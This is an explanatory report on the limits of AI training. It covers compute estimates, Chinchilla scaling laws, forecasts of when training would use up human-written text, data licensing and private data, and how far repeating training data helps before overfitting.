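# Data, Compute and the Cost of AI Supercomputers: What Limits AI Capability and Automation

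## What goes into training a model, and what a bottleneck is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Building one takes a very large amount of data, a great deal of computing power ("compute") and a learning method, the procedure that adjusts the program to fit the data. For most of a decade, developers have made models more capable by adding data and compute. Capital spending on AI is now close to $1 trillion a year, according to *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Researchers disagree about which ingredient now limits capability. The answer affects how much further progress will cost and how much paid work AI could take over in the next few years.

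### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta described it in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. On average, a token is about three quarters of an English word. The "405B" in the name refers to the model's 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that together determine what it predicts after any given text.

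Pre-training sets most of those numbers. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, then adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Meta ran this procedure over 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. To predict well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning.

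A model at this stage continues text but does not yet reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, starting with examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Most now add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it based on its scores. Meta used simpler methods for Llama 3.1. A more typical recent case is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. After pre-training on 33 trillion tokens, the company used fine-tuning and then RL to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields. It then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

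RL needs an environment, which consists of a task, a software setting to attempt it in, and an automatic way of scoring attempts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares this to a Pokémon game that the AI can replay billions of times, earning points for what it achieves. For a programming task, the environment might be faulty software with tests that pass once the fault is fixed. Nobody has to write out the solution, but the model must have some chance of finding it because, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. This is one reason pre-training and human demonstrations come before RL.

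Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed and the model goes to work. Running it to answer questions or carry out tasks is inference.

### Counting the compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how many of them training takes. Predicting a token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and so

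training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B this comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta reports. If the model reads the same dataset twice, the tokens count twice.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token, a design called "mixture of experts". Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that only these active parameters count when calculating training compute. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, so its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of Llama's total.

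Inference skips the adjustment step and takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B would have to process about 47 trillion tokens for its users before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. A popular model can pass that point, which affects how developers choose its size.

Chips provide the FLOP. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on around 16,000 H100s for about two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. At full rated speed they would have delivered about 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the run achieved roughly 46% of that, near the top of the 30–50% range that Epoch AI gives as typical. Training runs fall short of the rated speed because chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory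 or from other chips.

Analysts compare different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does this by dividing a chip's rated processing performance by that of an H100. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If all of it could work on one job as efficiently as Meta's cluster did, it would repeat the Llama run in about 15 hours.

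Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about 5 times a year since 2020 (uncertainty range 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Training costs have risen more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because each dollar buys more computing each year.

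### How to divide a budget between model and data

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The advice on how to balance model size against the amount of text has changed, and both of the classic answers are now outdated.

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

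Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they reported that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They attributed the disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to that team's use of the same schedule for shrinking the parameter adjustments whatever the length of the run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. Most of the earlier models were also very small. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.

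Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula, the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because human text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

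*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a graph and found that the published constants were wrong because the original fitting software had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Chinchilla itself. The corrected ones (E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085, β = 0.366) bring the ratio back to about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio hardly changes as budgets grow, because α and β are nearly equal.

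Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, by the figures in *ÜberWeb* (2026), or about 4,500 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the change to the fact that the Chinchilla ratio minimises only training compute, whereas a smaller model trained on more data needs less compute each time it is used. *Skaling* (2026) combines the Chinchilla formula with elements of Kaplan's and predicts the results of training runs more accurately in most of its tests. The simpler Chinchilla formula is still good enough to show how one input can come to limit the others.

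### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck in training is usefully defined as the input whose increase would raise capability most for a given extra cost. It is rarely a hard limit, because inputs can partly replace one another. For example, a larger model gets more out of the same text, and more text makes up for a smaller model. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, apply this test for bottlenecks across a wide range of training techniques. They also find that relieving one constraint often leaves another as the new bottleneck.

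Gopher illustrates the test. Adding 1% to its parameters or 1% to its tokens would have required the same extra compute. With the corrected constants, the extra parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.00018 and the extra tokens by about 0.00048, nearly three times as much. Data was therefore the bottleneck, even though DeepMind had plenty of unused text. The comparison assumes that new text costs nothing beyond the compute to process it. If a company has to pay people to write the text, each dollar spent on tokens lowers the loss by less, and the bottleneck may be different.

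The table shows how a shortage of text would affect training, starting from a model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B. It gives the loss above the unavoidable minimum E, first with the dataset fixed at 15.6 trillion tokens while parameters grow, and then with parameters and data growing together.

| Training compute | Parameter penalty, data frozen | Data penalty, data frozen | Total, data frozen | Total, both growing |
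|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 100 times more | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 times more | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.015 |

If the amount of data is fixed while the model grows, the parameter penalty shrinks and the data penalty stays the same, until the data penalty makes up almost all of the total. At that point, 10,000 times the compute improves the model only as much as 100 times would have with enough text. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises 100-fold in just under three years.

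These small differences can matter. The same formula puts the predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla only 0.03 apart, and Chinchilla scored nearly eight percentage points higher on MMLU. The exact values are less reliable because the formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained on older datasets. D in the formula also refers to fresh text, and repeated text helps less.

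Extra parameters can make up for missing data only up to a point. *The data black hole at the center of AI* calculates that even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data as a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss. With the corrected constants, the saving is only about sevenfold. To keep model size and data in balance while compute grows fivefold a year, developers need the supply of text to grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times, each year. A pre-training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would already need about 41 trillion tokens.

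### Quantity, quality and coverage

The D in the formula measures only the amount of data, so a page of advertising counts the same as a page of a physics textbook. "Running out of data" can therefore mean more than having too little of it. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of shortage.

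Data quantity is how much data there is of the kinds a developer already has. It grows when the developer adds more encyclopaedia articles, for example, or more coding environments of the same difficulty. Data quality is how skilled the work in the data is. Adding worked solutions by expert mathematicians raises it, and so does deleting bad text. Data coverage is the range of skills the data shows. Forethought gives the example of financial modelling, where a dataset may hold many finished spreadsheets but no record of the steps an analyst takes to build one.

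Developers often give up quantity to get quality. Meta deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This removed some good text along with website menus, but the models still improved. Meta also cut back subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment, and ended with a mix of about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Filtering and rebalancing don't help with a skill that nobody has written down, so a company could have more web text than it can process and still have nothing on how to operate a particular factory machine.

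### Rival answers

Four views of the main constraint are in circulation.

- Data: Forethought holds that limits on quantity and quality already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs, and that poor coverage could delay the automation of AI research, though it does not expect data to stop progress.
- Compute: Epoch AI describes AI progress as a story "dominated by scale", in line with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which, as Communications of the ACM's *Data Quality May Be All You Need* recounts, credited the field's successes to its use of available computing power.
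- Learning methods: Patel argues that the fault lies in how models learn, since a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood and a frontier model needs tens or hundreds of trillions.
- Money: Epoch AI also warns that continued scaling would require the construction of computing capacity to speed up, which is hard to finance when spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

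## How much human-written data exists, and when training would use it up

The argument that data is the main constraint is that training datasets are growing much faster than the public web. The datasets behind notable language models grew about 2.4 times a year between 2010 and 2024, while the public web grows by 0% to 10% a year. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually need more text than people have published. The standard forecast of when that would happen comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). The team, based at Epoch AI, reworked the paper in 2024, and the figures below come from that version.

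### From web pages to usable tokens

The team first estimated how many pages Google lists. They searched for 100 words whose frequency on the web they had already measured, and noted how many results Google reported for each. A word that appears on 1% of pages and returns 2.5 billion results, for instance, implies an index of 250 billion pages. That was in fact their median estimate, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Pages in Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, hold about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

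250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is a little higher, at 510 trillion tokens (130 to 2,100 trillion), because the team ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges, and some of those ranges extend further above the central estimate than below it. As a check, the team also estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up all the years gives about 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach. The team treats this total as an upper bound.

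Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise useless for training. The team concluded from earlier filtering experiments that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to keep once duplicates are removed. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion that are distinct and usable.

The last adjustment is for repetition. A model learns something from a second or third pass over the same text, though less each time, and the team judged that this makes the effective stock two to five times its actual size. Multiplying 100 trillion tokens of distinct text by about three gives the team's headline estimate of 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This estimate already includes the benefit of repeated passes, so multiplying it by the number of passes would count that benefit twice.

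### When demand would reach the stock

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways. The first extends the historical trend, in which the largest datasets grow 2.4 times a year, from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 58 trillion in 2026 and about 330 trillion in 2028. The second starts from the compute developers can probably afford and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. It gives similar results until about 2030, then grows more slowly because limits on chips, electricity and money slow the growth of compute. Weighting the two equally, they estimated that full use, when one training run uses the entire adjusted stock, would come at a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

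Errors in the estimated stock have little effect on the date when text runs out. With demand growing 2.4 times a year, a stock twice as large would last only about ten months longer, and one ten times as large about two years and seven months longer. For text to remain plentiful into the late 2030s, demand growth would therefore have to slow, since finding more text would not be enough.

The original 2022 forecast, however, was that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the summary published with the revision, explains the change. The first estimate was about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming that roughly half of it had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated collections, which raised the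 estimate fivefold, and that training on the same text repeatedly did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. The revised date is four years later because people learned to use existing text better, and the same could happen again.

Training small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, often called "overtraining", would use up the available text sooner. Raising the ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to 100 multiplies the text needed for a given amount of compute by the square root of five, or about 2.2. To see how far developers might go, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that divides a fixed compute budget between training and inference and sets its prices to maximise profit. If customers respond only weakly to price, the company stays close to the standard 20 tokens per parameter. If they respond strongly, the most profitable ratio can be as high as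 2,000. The forecast date for using all the text was 2027 at 100 tokens per parameter and 2025 at 2,000.

No developer had disclosed a training run near 300 trillion tokens by the end of that year. Very high ratios of training tokens to parameters are common only in small models, which need little compute per token. For example, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 were both trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gave the smaller model nearly 100 times the standard ratio and the larger one only about 11 times.

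### Text needed at each scale

The compute formula from the previous section, 6 × N × D, can be turned around to show how much text a run of a given size calls for. If r is the number of tokens per parameter, then N = D/r, and

D = √(r × compute ÷ 6)

The table applies this to four sizes of training run. The first is the largest run in Epoch AI's records, and the last is the size Epoch AI has projected to be feasible by 2030.

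| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at r = 20 | Tokens at r = 100 | Tokens at r = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 91 trillion | 130 trillion |
| 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 120 trillion | 270 trillion | 390 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 300 trillion | 670 trillion | 950 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 1,800 trillion | 2,600 trillion |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run would use all 300 trillion tokens at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 54 times the compute of the largest known run, a level that growth of five times a year would reach in about two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues give a higher figure, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because demand meets supply at about 400 trillion tokens in their projection.

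The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models that use all their parameters on every token. The best ratio may be much higher for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a model with 35 billion active parameters out of roughly a trillion, puts the compute-optimal range for its design at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. At those ratios, a training run would use up 300 trillion tokens at between 2.7 and 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only five to eleven times the compute of the largest known run.

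Other omissions make the table too pessimistic. Some training compute now goes to reinforcement learning, which uses tasks instead of web text. A developer short of text can also keep enlarging the model, though with the diminishing returns described earlier. Villalobos and colleagues expect that enlarging models on a fixed dataset of 300 trillion tokens would sustain three to six years of slowing progress before a plateau.

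### What developers have disclosed

The largest training sets disclosed in 2025 and 2026 are far below 300 trillion tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) used 36 trillion, and the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model (2026) used 33 trillion. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion in the main phase of pre-training and another 3.55 trillion from the same collection in a later phase. Qwen3 was on the projected trend, with 2.4 times the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 a year earlier. The 2026 models fall well short of the 58 trillion that the trend implied.

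This does not show that text has become scarce at the frontier. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest known training run, and 33 trillion tokens is far more than the classic ratio requires for a run of DeepSeek's size. Companies with much bigger runs do not say how much text they use, and regulation has not forced them to be precise. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), dated the day the model went on the European Union market, gives the amount of text only as a checkbox range, and the highest range is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

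Microsoft AI's technical report provides a check on the forecast. Its own crawl began with 1.2 trillion pages. Removing adult material, policy violations, sites full of AI-generated text and other unwanted pages left 794 billion. Removing exact copies left 423 billion, and removing near-copies left 190 billion. Common Crawl added another 24 billion. The total of 214 billion is close to the 250 billion pages that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for Google's index, so their starting point looks sound.

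The forecast's allowance for quality looks generous compared with Microsoft AI's filtering of its own crawl. Of 73 billion distinct English pages, the company kept 4.6 billion as general web text, or about 6%, although pages on science and code went through separate filters. Together with books, PDFs and public code, this gave it 29.2 trillion distinct tokens, compared with roughly 100 trillion in the forecast. Since this counts only distinct text, it can be multiplied by three to allow for repetition, which gives about 88 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run would use all of that at 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, less than five times the compute of the largest known run. A developer with looser rules could gather more, but this is strong evidence that the stock is towards the bottom of the published range.

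The same report shows how unevenly the shortage falls.

| Type of text | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

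Microsoft AI trained its model on the mathematics data more than five times but left at least 12 trillion tokens unused, mostly general web pages and text in other languages. The company caps any one dataset at eight passes. With the same mix, the mathematics data would reach that cap in a run of about 44 trillion tokens, only 50% longer than its actual run. Adding general web text would not help, since the developers found that it made little difference to how well models predicted graduate-level physics.

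An earlier experiment at the company suggests that narrow data hurts larger training runs more. Its developers trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, one on a mix heavy in science and the other on a mix that was about half code. The science-heavy model was better at predicting scientific text at first, as the developers had expected from smaller tests. Midway through training, the code-heavy model overtook it, even on science. The developers suspect the cause was two sources of good scientific text that contained many near-duplicates and little variety. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3% of the code-heavy mix.

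Few developers have said how likely they think a real data shortage is. Villalobos and colleagues cite one exception, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that insufficient data would stall scaling.

### Access, licences and new human text

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, or put their pages behind a paywall. Microsoft reports that it respects both, along with other opt-outs, and excludes sites on a US government list of piracy markets. Blocking reduces the amount of training data, but it may harm quality and coverage more, because the sites with the most reason to block crawlers are those that pay people to write, such as newspapers and scientific publishers.

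Licences can restore some of the data that blocking removes. Microsoft AI buys books and journals from publishers, and DeepSeek lists licensed data alongside public internet text in the model card for V4. The volumes are small compared with the web (all of Microsoft AI's books and journals total 0.6 trillion tokens), so licensing mainly improves the quality and coverage of training data.

The law could have a much larger effect, because a rule that restricted developers to text that is out of copyright or openly licensed would immediately make data the bottleneck. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues assembled Common Corpus from such text, and they describe it as the largest open dataset for pre-training. It holds about two trillion tokens. Even if repetition tripled its effective size, it would support a training run of only about 10²⁵ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter, less than a third of the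 compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

US courts have not gone that far. In June 2025, in a case authors brought against Anthropic, a federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. A ruling like this makes text more expensive but leaves most of it available for training.

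It also gives developers a reason to buy printed books, as does the spread of AI-written text online. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, relays a 404 Media report that AI firms buy books printed before 2022 in lots of 1,000 to 1 million. Based on figures from Villalobos and colleagues, books in one well-known training collection average about 140,000 tokens, so a million books would add 0.14 trillion tokens. That is about a quarter of Microsoft AI's supply of books and journals but a negligible share of 300 trillion tokens.

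A shrinking share of new text on the web comes from people. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. New questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell from more than 200,000 a month to fewer than 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, according to *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The most skilled contributors were also the most likely to leave.

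Villalobos and colleagues calculate that doubling the web's growth from 10% to 20% a year for a decade would add only about as much data as one year's growth in demand, so slower growth would also have little effect on the total stock. But it would leave gaps in coverage. Software released after programmers stopped discussing their work in public will have few written solutions for a model to learn from.

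Text in languages other than English adds both quantity and coverage to training data, but unequally. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. The actual share may be higher, because Microsoft lists many Chinese and Japanese sites among the largest sources in its own crawl. A company that wants a model fluent in Chinese culture and law may well face a shortage of text, even though Microsoft AI leaves most of its non-English text unused.

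### Private text, images, audio and video

The largest untapped supply of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as much. Email might add about 600 trillion. Adding platforms and messages to the high estimate for the indexed web brings the raw total to about 3,000 trillion, but demand is growing so fast that the extra text would delay full use by only about a year and a half. Even that is optimistic, because much of the material is short and repetitive, rival companies own different parts of it, and training on private messages would seriously breach privacy.

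Companies do use some private text to teach models what people ask for. Microsoft trains on conversations with its Copilot assistant from consumers who have not opted out, but only after pre-training. It uses the users' messages as a starting point and has its own model write the answers. This adds almost nothing to the stock of human writing.

A company could also pay people to write. The same team estimates that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paid writing makes sense for rare skills, where a small amount of text helps a lot, but not for producing training data in bulk.

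Images and video are harder to count, because nobody knows how much a language model learns from an image. Villalobos and colleagues assume that an image is worth about 30 text tokens, midway on a logarithmic scale between an estimate of three and the hundreds that image-processing software typically uses. They therefore estimate that the world's images amount to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. The video figure appears to contain an error, since multiplying their stated inputs gives roughly three times as much. Either total could in principle add to the supply of training data, but at current growth rates it would delay the point when data runs out by only a few years.

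Speech is a smaller source. The team estimates that it yields at most four or five tokens a second, so ten years of YouTube uploads would contain at most about 50 trillion tokens, before removing music, silence and repetition. Transcribed speech adds to the amount of data just as web text does, and it includes explanations that people give aloud but never write down.

Some developers already mix pictures into pre-training. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, was trained on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, according to its technical report, which Raschka quotes in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. The clearest benefit is that video can show things nobody has written down, such as how to fit a pipe or use a piece of software. It is much less certain that video can replace text for learning law or mathematics. Astronomy and genomics data would come to about a million trillion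 tokens at face value, but they are noisy and highly repetitive, and nobody has established how much they would improve a language model.

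## How far the same text can be reused

A developer that runs short of new text can still use more compute on the text it has. It can train for more passes, train a larger model, or change the training method so that the model learns more from each pass. Until about 2023, developers trained most large language models on their data only once, so there was little evidence on how much a second or a tenth pass would help.

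### The four-pass rule

The standard early answer came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes. They then fitted a formula that converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of fresh data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. D′ is the effective data, which replaces D in the Chinchilla scaling law. R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value, and the team estimated it from its runs at about 15.

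With four passes, R is 3 and D′ is 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7, times the unique data. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times the unique data, and forty passes about 15 times. The limit is 16 times, no matter how many passes are added.

In the best-known result, the largest model had a loss only 0.5% higher when it was trained for four passes over 44 billion unique tokens than when it was trained for one pass over 178 billion. Much heavier reuse helped when the dataset was very small. With 100 million unique tokens, using 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and passes more than halved the loss but took about 7,000 times the compute.

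In this formula, effective data can level off but never fall, so an extra pass never makes the model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues did see models get worse after too many passes, but they left most of those runs out of the fit. They expected suitable regularisation (any method that discourages a model from memorising its training text) to prevent the problem.

### When another pass does harm

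A model that reads the same text too often overfits. It memorises details that don't carry over to new text, and its loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built this into the scaling law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. Their law counts every repeated token as if it were fresh, then adds a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of the penalty is

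P × R × N/U

where P is a fitted constant and N is the number of parameters. The penalty doubles if the repeats double, if the model doubles in size, or if the unique data halves. More detailed versions fit the runs better, and in those the damage from each extra pass is greater than from the one before.

This changes how a developer should spend extra compute. The team trained the model that each of three laws predicted would be best for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

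| Scaling law | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

Muennighoff's team had advised the opposite, using smaller models and making more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla formula, which Muennighoff's team had fitted to DeepMind's runs instead of its own. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in the team's single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99%, and with them the two analyses agree.

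Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens more directly, by training matching models on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth as much as 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half after about five passes when the model processed 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

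Their formula for how much repetition raises the loss uses almost the same ratio, R × N/U. At 20 tokens per parameter, and assuming four bytes to a token, it implies that replacing fresh text with repeats raises the loss by about 0.005 for two passes, 0.03 for four, 0.17 for eight and 0.8 for sixteen. The predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla was 0.03, so even four passes are noticeably worse than fresh text. They can still be well worth making if no fresh text is available.

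The timing of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong found that models did worse when they trained on one part of the dataset several times in a row before moving on to the next, even though every token appeared the same number of times.

With a fixed training recipe and a fixed amount of text, more compute eventually stops helping. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predicted the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the data. Within the range they tested, any further compute made the model worse, whether it was used to train a larger model or to make more passes.

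### Whether small experiments predict large models

The largest models have hundreds of times more parameters than most of those in these experiments. If the harm from repetition depends only on the ratio of model size to unique data, small experiments are a good guide to large models, because a developer can increase both together. Chai and Xiong found roughly this pattern. With the dataset fixed at 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the dataset grew with the model.

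Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached a more pessimistic result. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and kept Muennighoff's formula, but let R* vary with model size and with the number of unique tokens per parameter. Their law divides training into three regimes:

- Compute-bound: more passes over the same text still lower the loss.
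- Data-bound: repetition has given nearly all it can, and only new text helps.
- Model-bound: neither more passes nor more text helps, and the model has to grow.

The compute-bound regime shrinks as models grow. With the team's constants and 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is about 8 for a model of 100 million parameters, 4 for 600 million and 2 for 3 billion. Extending the same constants to 70 billion parameters gives about 0.6, so unlimited repetition would help only as much as 60% more unique data.

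There are good reasons to doubt an extrapolation that long. The largest controlled test is Muennighoff's 8.7-billion-parameter model. The constants from Qin and colleagues imply a loss for that run about 2% above the single-pass result, four times the gap that Muennighoff's team measured, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different text. Chai and Xiong also dispute how Qin and colleagues estimated the value of repeats. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted curve, where small errors in the loss become large errors in that value, and concluded that repeats are worth less when there is more text per parameter. Chai and Xiong calculated the value directly from measured runs and found that it rises with the amount of text per parameter.

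The studies agree that a developer with a fixed dataset can't copy the best number of passes from a small model to a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026) tested this in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, using 100 million tokens of specialist text, mixed with general web text in a ratio of four to one. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, 16 passes beat eight for a model of 50 million parameters. For a model of 520 million, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 and used half the training tokens. Wang and Kanamori had more success when they fitted the whole loss curve at several small sizes and used it to choose three pass counts to try at the larger size.

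Commercial practice suggests that moderate repetition still works in bigger models. Microsoft AI, for example, made about five passes over its mathematics data. But mathematics made up only about 5% of that training mix, and the company had no equal amount of fresh mathematics data to compare it with.

### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

The limit that Chai and Xiong found depends partly on the training recipe. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up. This makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting constant P by about 70%.

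Strong weight decay makes single-pass training slightly worse, so it helps only when data is scarce relative to compute. With 250 million unique tokens, the team predicted that strong decay would give a lower loss above about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, strong decay lowered the loss from 2.90 to 2.81. The best model under strong decay also had 2.5 billion parameters instead of 5 billion and trained for four passes instead of two.

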